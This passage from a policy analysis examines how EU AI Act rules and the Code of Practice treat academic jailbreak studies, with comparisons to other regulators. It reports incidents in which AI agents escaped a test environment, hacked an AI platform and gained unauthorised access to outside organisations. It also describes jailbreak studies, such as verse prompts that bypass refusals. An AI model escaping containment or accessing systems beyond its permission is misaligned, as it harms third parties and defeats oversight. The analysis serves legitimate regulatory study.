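The update should be complete "within a reasonable amount of time" after the provider learns of the grounds for it. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Measure 7.7 gives the provider five more business days to send the AI Office a confirmed update. Even a prompt provider could therefore take five weeks. Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to keep improving their safeguards in response to what they learn, so the provider can address the weakness before the update is complete.

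Regular report updates can miss a new attack. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) have stayed the same. A new jailbreak can make a model more dangerous without changing any of these. The Framework assessment, due at least every 12 months, has no such exception.

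If the provider concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures before it proceeds. These may include restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risk. Anthropic followed a similar sequence with Fable 5, although it acted after the US government intervened.

The Code does not specify whether a quick fix makes an update unnecessary. A provider that blocks an attack within a day could argue that its justification holds again. But its earlier tests missed the weakness, and the provider would need to try new prompts from the same attack class to show that the fix blocks more than the published attack.

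### When a jailbreak becomes a serious incident

Serious-incident reporting depends on actual harm, so a jailbreak in a controlled study does not count as a serious incident. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send an initial report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, except in exceptional circumstances. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The same deadlines apply if the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm.

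A published attack becomes relevant if someone uses it and causes such harm. The provider must then analyse the root cause, including any way the user got around its safeguards. The initial report can omit this analysis, but the final report must include it and is due within 60 days after the provider resolves the incident.

A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no separate reporting deadline, although Measure 7.6 lists them as possible grounds for updating the Model Report. A test is hard to describe as a near miss if the researchers never intended to use the model's answer. The term fits much better if the provider finds in its logs that a real attacker used the same technique and failed only at a later step.

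### Bringing in external evaluators

If a paper leads to a new full assessment, Appendix 3.5 requires the provider to have independent outsiders evaluate the systemic risk in question, with two exceptions. The paper alone does not create this obligation.

One exception to the requirement for independent external evaluation applies when the provider has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

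The other exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks than the reference model, and the provider must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A model can serve as a reference only if there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If a jailbreak paper ends that status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or apply the whole chapter to the models that depended on the old one. A paper about an old model could therefore lead to outside testing of a newer model that relied on it as a reference.

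Signatories must also give external evaluators free access after release, with the same exception for similarly safe models. Under Measure 3.5, providers can't retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This gives researchers part of the safe harbour they have asked for. But providers select the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves, and the measure does not clearly protect an academic who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary customer account.

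The AI Office is now working out which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the Office published on 21 October, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to how the Office would score financial and management independence, which is difficult to judge when the provider pays for the test. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change.

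The workshop covered evaluators that providers engage. The June *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

A qualified evaluator also needs enough access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access and match each to one part of the glossary's definition of "appropriate".

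| Level | What evaluators get | Matching standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can send prompts and read outputs, with minimal information about the model | Best practice | Minor updates or low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some access to the model's internal workings and substantial information | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information | More innovative methods | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

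The researchers made this match themselves, and a provider could misuse it to claim that AL1 is always enough, since the definition accepts best practice. That claim is doubtful for a full assessment because Appendix 3.2 separately requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation.

AL1 could be enough for checking one published jailbreak, though, if the evaluator can also switch off the filters and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Evaluators may be shorter of time than of access. Charnock and colleagues note that two external evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code suggests 20 business days.

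Embedded evaluation would give evaluators access similar to an employee's over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop on this method in January 2027. It asked, among other things, whether evaluators should see incident records and monitoring systems, what they may publish, and on what grounds a provider may redact their findings. An embedded evaluator could check whether anyone had used a published attack on the provider's live service, and whether the provider had known about the weakness before the paper came out. The AI Office has so far only asked for views, and the Code does not expressly require embedded evaluation.

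### What the Code leaves to the provider

The chapter sets no attack success rate above which a safeguard fails, no deadline for answering a published attack, and no rule for how much weight a provider must give to outside research. The provider decides whether a paper gives it reasonable grounds to act, even though it would bear the cost of acting.

There are good reasons not to set a maximum success rate. A limit of 5%, for example, would mean little unless the Code also specified the judge and the number of attempts. Even then, a rate tolerable for one kind of request might be disastrous for another. Recital (f) states that finding the best ways to assess and ensure safety "remains an evolving challenge", and a fixed test could soon be out of date.

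A duty to carry out a full assessment after each new jailbreak would also take staff away from more serious risks. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes research, co-written by the AI Office, into how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden.

Critics object that this leaves too much to providers. GovAI argues that existing requirements give them "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that outsiders have little insight into how they respond to new findings. It recommends that providers report how robust their safeguards are and link each capability threshold to a named response. An open letter from civil society groups, politicians and researchers, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), says that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations.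 The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes the related criticism that providers take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

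The AI Office has more access to a provider's reasons than the public does. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed with a model. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and to show them to the Office on request. A decision that a serious jailbreak paper does not justify an update could well count as a key decision. But the Office has to know to ask, and the chapter does not require the provider to volunteer its reasons or send them to the paper's authors.

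The case for flexibility is therefore strong on success rates but weaker on deadlines. The chapter already sets fixed times for incident reports and for sending updates to the AI Office, so its drafters did not consider deadlines unworkable. A short deadline for a first answer, separate from any deadline for a fix, would only require the provider to say whether it had tried the attack, whether its Model Report relied on the safeguard in question, and what it planned to do. The provider would not have to assess every attack fully.

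## What the AI Office can do with a published study

If a provider decides that a jailbreak paper gives it no reason to act, the AI Office can disagree. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines. The Act assigns some of these powers to "the Commission" and others to "the AI Office", but the difference rarely matters in practice. More importantly, the Act's wording does not always set a higher standard of evidence for the powers with heavier consequences for the provider.

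### How a paper reaches the Office

The Office can find the paper on its own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* page, it may take "the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers comply, and it needs no complaint to start. A Commission official said the Office would also monitor concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An academic can therefore write to the Office like anyone else, but Article 89 does not oblige it to act on the letter.

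Under Article 89, only downstream providers, meaning companies whose AI systems include a general-purpose model, have a right to complain. A complaint must set out the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the model's provider broke them. The form is on the European Commission's page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission encourages supporting evidence and does not accept anonymous complaints. A firm that sells a customer-service chatbot could attach a paper describing an attack on the underlying model. It would still have to connect the attack to a particular duty, which most jailbreak papers don't do, and it would have to accuse its own supplier by name.

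Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but not for infringements of Articles 53 to 55. An academic therefore can't use it to complain that Google or Mistral tested a model badly. They could use it for a paper about an AI system, such as an image generator that falls under the new ban on intimate imagery, if the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for that system.

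The whistleblower tool is older than the two complaint channels. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission launched it in late November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders, who can report anonymously. A researcher with an ordinary customer account doesn't qualify, but an employee could report that the company had reproduced a published attack and left its Model Report unchanged. That would give the Office far more information than the paper could.

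### Qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can also bring a paper to the Office, which must then decide how to respond. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. Most work in academia, and the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code, among the members.

The panel may issue a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 90* page. It may also issue one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give its reasons and contain at least:

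- the provider's point of contact
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and the panel could meet it before anyone had replicated an attack. Identifying a concrete risk is harder. The poetry study found that models answer more harmful requests when the requests are written in verse, but this does not identify a concrete risk from any particular model. A paper would come much closer if it showed that the current version of a named model gives correct and detailed help with a nerve agent once an attack has bypassed its filter.

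The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time. If at least three members ask, the chair may have hearings organised to gather evidence, where the panel could question the paper's authors and the provider. Issuing the alert requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members, which on a plain reading means 31 of all 60, not a majority of those voting. For a paper about a serious attack, finding 31 members who have read it may be harder than meeting the legal standard.

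The panel can also ask the Commission to get information from a provider on its behalf. Only a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a task, can make the request, and it needs the support of a third of the members, or 20. Members who are preparing an alert on their own initiative may therefore need a rapporteur before they can find out whether the provider has already tested the attack.

Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks start only when it receives the answer. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under the binding text the Office may close an alert without acting.

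### The evidence each power requires

For each step, the table quotes the wording closest to a standard of evidence. Most of it comes from the AI Act, but the wording on interim measures comes from a 2026 implementing regulation.

| Step | Wording on evidence | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | A majority vote of the panel |
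| Information request (Article 91) | "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | Nothing |
| Evaluation of compliance (Article 92) | Information gathered under Article 91 "is insufficient" | An information request, and consultation of the AI Board |
| Evaluation of systemic risk (Article 92) | None; "in particular" after a qualified alert | Consultation of the AI Board |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | An evaluation |
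| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "necessary and appropriate" | Nothing stated |
| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | Urgency, and "a prima facie finding of an infringement" | Nothing stated |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider acted "intentionally or negligently" | Preliminary findings, and a chance to reply |

### Asking for information

The Commission can request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* page contains no requirement that the Office suspect non-compliance, so the Office could send a request on the basis of a single unreplicated study, or without any study at all. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading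 answers.

Of the AI Office's powers, the power to request information suits a new jailbreak paper best. The Office could ask whether the provider has rerun the attack, which filters were on, what the logs show about real use, and whether the Model Report relies on the safeguard that failed. The provider has this information and the researchers usually don't. Before sending a formal request, the Office may also start a structured dialogue, a less formal way to get the same answers.

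### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if its information requests have not produced enough. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model that the Act classifies as having them, "in particular" after a qualified alert. "In particular" implies that an alert is the typical reason but not a necessary one. On the plain text, the Office could test such a model after reading a paper, without waiting for an alert, as long as it consulted the AI Board.

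The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did. The rules let the Commission request much more than the programming interface that academics use. Access may extend to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, which is useful when a test involves tens of thousands of prompts.

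The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. To check a published jailbreak, the Office would mainly need to run the attack with each safeguard switched on and off, and demanding the weights for that alone would be hard to justify. If the provider has since blocked the attack, an earlier version of the model might be more useful, but nothing in Article 92 or the rest of the regulation expressly requires providers to keep old versions.

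The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Many commercial evaluators have such contracts, and the regulation does not automatically exclude them. However, the provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection is clearly justified.

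A paper's authors would be an awkward choice even without such contracts. They know the attack best, but they would be checking their own result.

### Requiring changes or a recall

The European Commission's *Article 93* page has the strictest wording for mitigation measures, such as a better filter. The Commission may request them if its evaluation of the model has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A published paper cannot meet this condition, however good it is, because the concern must come from the Commission's own evaluation, but it can be a reason to carry one out.

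The Act does not mention an evaluation or serious concern as a condition for more drastic measures. The Commission may restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act would allow the Commission to recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to request a safeguard such as a new filter.

The Commission would be unwise to seek a recall on the basis of a jailbreak paper alone, although the text leaves room for a recall without an evaluation. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and a provider would certainly argue that a recall is unnecessary if a filter would solve the problem. To answer, the Commission would need to know how well the filter worked, which in most cases means testing it.

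Article 93 also lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties on testing and systemic risk. In a case about a jailbreak, the Commission would therefore normally have to request mitigation measures or a restriction.

A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If a paper describes a jailbreak, for example, a provider could promise to test its model against that whole class of attacks before each release. If the provider broke that promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

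### Interim measures

A full evaluation may take too long if an attack is dangerous and easy to copy. In Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission therefore provides for interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

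A jailbreak paper could help to show urgency. It would do less to support the finding of an infringement, because the Act does not require a model to resist every attack. The Commission would also need evidence about the provider's conduct, such as a Model Report showing that the provider never tested the safeguard. It could get that evidence quickly through an information request, so a paper and an incriminating reply might together be enough.

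A provider could also challenge the power to impose interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such measures, and the Commission created them in a regulation about the "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and proceedings. The courts would have to decide whether that is a sufficient legal basis.

### Fines and the right to reply

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission must first find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently" (European Commission, *Article 101*), so a failed safeguard is not enough by itself.

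The AI Office can use a published paper to help establish when a provider could have known about a weakness, even if the paper's attack success rate is unreliable. A provider that missed an attack nobody had thought of may not have been negligent, but it would find it much harder to argue this if it had received the paper, never tested the attack and left its safeguards unchanged for a year.

The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer. If a provider claimed that its filter blocked a published attack when its own tests showed the opposite, the Commission could fine it for that answer, whether or not the attack revealed a breach of Article 55.

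Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. Three weeks is enough time to rerun an attack, but the Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most model evaluations. A provider that started testing only when the findings arrived would probably need an extension, which the Commission can grant.

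The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. A provider therefore can't escape a fine by replacing the model that a paper tested. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, so the evidence has to convince judges who can reassess it.

### What happens to secret prompts

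Bisconti and colleagues kept the poems from their study private. If they gave them to the Commission for use in a case against one of the nine providers, that company would want to see them, because it might have to pay hundreds of millions of euros. Other studies that withhold their prompts have the same problem.

The poems could stay secret at first, because a provider has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings. The Commission could also use the poems in an evaluation without showing them to the provider, because it may require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access. This would also stop the provider from blocking those particular poems during the test.

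More people could see the documents after the preliminary findings. Under the rules on access to the file in Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission must give the provider, on request, every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts redacted. It must also show the whole file, unredacted, to a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider. These people may not pass the documents on, and the Commission can require them to read the most sensitive ones on its premises.

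The Commission can withhold a document from the outside experts too, but only in exceptional circumstances. It has to weigh the provider's right to be heard against the harm that disclosure would cause the party who submitted the document. This test works well for business secrets but poorly for dangerous prompts, because a leak of the poems would mainly harm the public and might do the researchers very little harm.

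Researchers who volunteer material for such proceedings accept that others may get access to it under these rules. They may also have to explain why each document is confidential and supply a redacted version. If they don't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. An academic who has promised a university ethics board that nobody outside the team will see the prompts should read the rules before sending the prompts.

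Sending the prompts through the Scientific Panel might protect them better, because the right of access does not cover the panel's confidential information and internal documents. But the regulation does not specify whether a researcher's prompts become a panel document when the panel receives them, and the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

To check the result, the outside experts would want to run the poems on the model, and the provider's systems would normally record the poems. The power to switch off logging covers only the Commission's access, so the terms of disclosure would have to cover logging of the experts' tests separately.

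The rules let the Commission use secret prompts to start an investigation but make it hard to base a fine on prompts that nobody on the provider's side has examined. It is safer for the Commission to treat the study as a lead, write new prompts from the same attack class, and build the case on its own results. It would still have to disclose enough of its test for the provider to contest it, but it would not depend on the researchers' willingness to share their prompts.

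### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, MLex). Many of the questions concerned copyright.

Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how these developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked how they take account of safety recommendations from outside the company. Of the reported requests, this last one comes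 closest to addressing published jailbreaks, though it would also cover many other kinds of advice.

Euractiv also reported that a company that ignores a request will get a second request before it risks a fine. This may explain the title "Simple request for information", which Mätzler noticed on the August letters. Article 101 does not require a second request.

By mid-October the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

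The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and has since contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case where a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert, so the panel seems to have influenced an investigation without issuing one.

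None of the announcements or press reports about these steps cites an academic jailbreak paper as the reason for any of them. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were real intrusions into other organisations' systems, and the companies had disclosed them themselves. Most of the requests have not been published in full, so a paper may have prompted an individual question. But there is no public record of the Office handling a study like the one on poetry.

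### How many people do this work

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in late July 2026. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36, so the exact number depends on the date or on who is counted.

The official said the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Some reports were less cautious and said the safety staff was about to double. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, McNeil (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people".

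Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the AI Office on model testing, and the Commission has hired specialists such as the evaluation group METR to help it recognise signs of losing control over AI, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in March. Even with this help, the Office's team is too small to rerun every jailbreak that researchers publish while also reading Model Reports and investigating incidents.

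Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. For jailbreak papers, that would mean setting aside most results on small or outdated models. For the remaining results, an information request would take the Office little work because the provider has to do the testing. The Office would then risk relying on the provider's own account of the attack, so it would need enough staff to check some of the answers itself.

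## How other fields of regulation have treated a single study

The AI Office has not publicly acted on an academic jailbreak paper, so it is unclear how much weight it would give one. Regulators of cars, food, security chips and medicines have each had to decide how to respond to a single study, and their decisions are well documented.

### Volkswagen and the three diesel cars

The study that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to convince European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx). The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, planned to do this by testing diesel cars sold in the United States, according to a timeline from West Virginia University's engine research centre (CAFEE, 2019). Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) told a conference that the centre received about $69,000 for the work.

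*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars fitted with portable instruments and driven over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yet when the two dirtier cars followed the official test cycle on rollers in a state laboratory, both met the limit easily.

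The researchers found no fault codes in any of the three cars. In their summary, they named no manufacturer and accused nobody of cheating, and they drew conclusions only about those three cars. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* later identified the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The two Volkswagens polluted more than the BMW.

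According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015), the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator opened investigations after the study came out in May 2014. Volkswagen ran its own tests and blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to recalibrate them.

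The Californian regulator started its own laboratory and road tests in May 2015 to check whether the recall had worked. It found little improvement and widened its investigation. In the technical meetings that followed, Volkswagen disclosed that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during testing. In August the regulators refused to certify the 2016 models until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the study.

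The university's measurements did not prove the violation. US law bans "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving, but high readings on the road could have had another cause. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the researchers with raising questions that led the agencies to investigate. The agencies then based their case on their own tests and the company's admission.

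Three cars were enough to justify an investigation because the excess was so large and cars of the same model normally run the same software. Routine checks by manufacturers and the EPA had missed the problem for years. A week after the notice, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its regular checks, and in November it accused Volkswagen of using them in larger engines too. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles, and the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

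### The Séralini rat study

In September 2012, Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a two-year feeding study in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They concluded that NK603, a genetically modified maize, and low doses of the weedkiller Roundup caused tumours and other severe illnesses in rats. NK603 was already approved for food and animal feed in the EU, so the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) whether the approval still had a sound basis.

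EFSA published an initial review eight days after the request and its final review before the end of November. It assessed the study's objectives, design, feed and treatments, statistics and reporting, and found serious defects. EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data* explains that the study used too few rats to distinguish an effect of the maize from chance, especially in a strain that often develops tumours anyway. Organisations in six member states also found that the data did not support the conclusions. Four of the national assessments found no need to reopen the safety evaluation, while the Italian assessment and one of the two French ones did not examine that question.

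Séralini and colleagues did not answer EFSA's request for more information directly, but in a general reply to their critics they accepted that their groups were too small for conclusions about cancer or mortality. The journal later retracted the paper, and another journal republished it in 2014. In the *Republished study*, the researchers defended their group size by saying that they had followed the design of an earlier industry study and had no reason to plan a cancer study with 50 rats per group. This fairly explains how they came to design the experiment that way, but it doesn't make the tumour results more reliable.

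EFSA kept its earlier assessment of NK603, but judging the study inadequate did not show that its claim was false. The Commission therefore funded a new two-year trial, partly to address concerns raised by the paper. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues reported the results in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (2019). They used a strain of rat less prone to tumours, with 50 rats of each sex per group in the cancer part, and found no harmful effects that they attributed to the maize.

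Male rats on the diet with the most Roundup-treated maize died early more often than the controls. Pituitary tumours killed 17 of these males and 12 controls, but the tumours were slightly less common in these males than in the controls, at 58% against 62%. The researchers attributed the deaths to the rats' higher body weight. Females on the same diet died less often than the controls, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chance or weight is a more likely explanation for the male deaths than the maize, but the trial can't rule out a small effect.

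Even a trial of this size is not very sensitive. If 10% of untreated rats develop a condition, a trial with 50 rats per group has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate in treated rats reaches about 32%. With 100 rats per group, the rate must still reach about 24%. The campaign group Testbiotech, in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence*, said the trial was of limited value for judging the overall risks of such crops. G-TwYST and GRACE (2018), two EU-funded research projects that ran such trials, drew a different lesson and recommended that the EU stop requiring feeding studies for new genetically modified plants unless there is a specific concern to test.

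The follow-up trial appeared more than six years after the original paper. In *Conclusions d'études commandées relatives à la toxicité ou non des OGM*, Gérard Menuel, a French member of parliament, put the cost of the French and European research programmes at more than €15 million. Inf'OGM, a French news site on genetically modified crops, says that Séralini's study cost €3 million and that people were wrong to expect the new projects to confirm or refute it. Séralini's team had tested Roundup on its own, for example, but the trial by Steinberg and colleagues did not.

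### How evaluators rate attacks on security chips

Passports, bank cards and login keys contain chips that store secret cryptographic keys. Manufacturers can have these chips certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A licensed laboratory attacks the chip, and a certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

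Someone with enough time and money can extract the secrets from almost any chip, so evaluators rate how difficult each attack is. They assign points for the time, expertise and equipment the attack requires, how much the attacker must know about the design, and how many chips the attacker needs. They score developing the attack and repeating it on another chip separately, then add the two scores. For smart cards and similar devices, an attack that scores 31 points or more is beyond even an attacker with "high" potential, the strongest kind a chip has to resist. At the most demanding level of testing, a chip fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores below 31.

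In Europe, a group of certification bodies, laboratories, chip makers and card companies, known as JHAS, maintains a shared list of attacks and agrees on how to rate them so that laboratories apply this system consistently. It keeps some details confidential. When researchers publish a new technique, the group can add it to the list, and laboratories must consider it in later evaluations.

Two flaws in chips made by the German company Infineon show what can happen when an attack is missing from the list. In early 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in Brno and their partners found that an Infineon software library generated weak RSA keys. The security of RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. The library chose its primes in such a regular way that an attacker could work out a private key from the public one, without touching the chip. For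 2,048-bit keys, a common length, the researchers estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time.

The flaw, known as ROCA, affected certified products and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and made the flaw public in October, so the manufacturer and its customers had about eight months to prepare. Estonia learned of the problem at the end of August. On 3 November it suspended the affected cards' digital certificates, which people used to log in and sign documents, until the cardholders updated them.

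EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published in September 2024, was much harder to exploit. Roche measured electromagnetic signals from an Infineon chip while it produced a digital signature, and recovered the key from tiny differences in timing. An attacker would need to obtain the device, open it and use equipment worth about €11,000. According to Roche, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels.

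The attack worked on YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to their accounts. Their maker, Yubico, learned of the flaw in April 2024 and replaced the Infineon library in new devices, but it could not update those already sold. Infineon had written a fix by the time Roche published, but as far as Roche knew, the fix had not yet passed a certification evaluation.

Both studies were easier to judge than Séralini's. If a researcher recovers a private key, anyone can check that it matches the public one, and a single success proves that the attack is possible. It is harder to judge how many people could repeat the attack, and the point system helps with that. EUCLEAK required an expert with a stolen device and a laboratory, whereas ROCA required only a public key and computing time.

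Under the EU's own certification scheme, which is based on the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025, the certificate holder must analyse any new vulnerability and how difficult it would be to exploit. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A new attack therefore leads to a fresh assessment but does not automatically invalidate the certificate.

### One clinical trial or two

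Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to support their claims with "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long took the plural to mean at least two trials, partly because an ineffective drug can appear to work by chance. By the usual standard, the probability of this is about 2.5% in a single trial and 0.025 × 0.025, or about one in 1,600, in two independent trials. A second trial also helps reveal errors specific to the first, such as an unusual group of patients or a badly run hospital.

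The FDA accepted single trials in some cases, and in 1997 Congress expressly allowed it to rely on one trial together with confirmatory evidence. A single trial might be enough if the disease was rare, or if a large trial at many hospitals had shown that a drug prevented deaths and giving patients a placebo in a second trial would be unethical. These exceptions became common, and between 2005 and 2012 more than a third of the approved uses of new drugs rested on one main trial.

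In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, a senior official, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. They argued that regulators have other ways to be confident that a drug works. The FDA now normally looks for additional support in other evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body, rather than in a second trial.

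Turning the old two-trial rule into a requirement for two jailbreak studies would be a mistake. Requiring more evidence for a drug protects patients, because the company has to prove that the drug works before selling it. An AI model is usually already on sale when a jailbreak paper appears, so requiring a second paper before the regulator could ask a question would mainly protect the provider. The statistical argument is still useful for more serious decisions, as long as the studies are independent.

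### How far the comparisons hold for AI models

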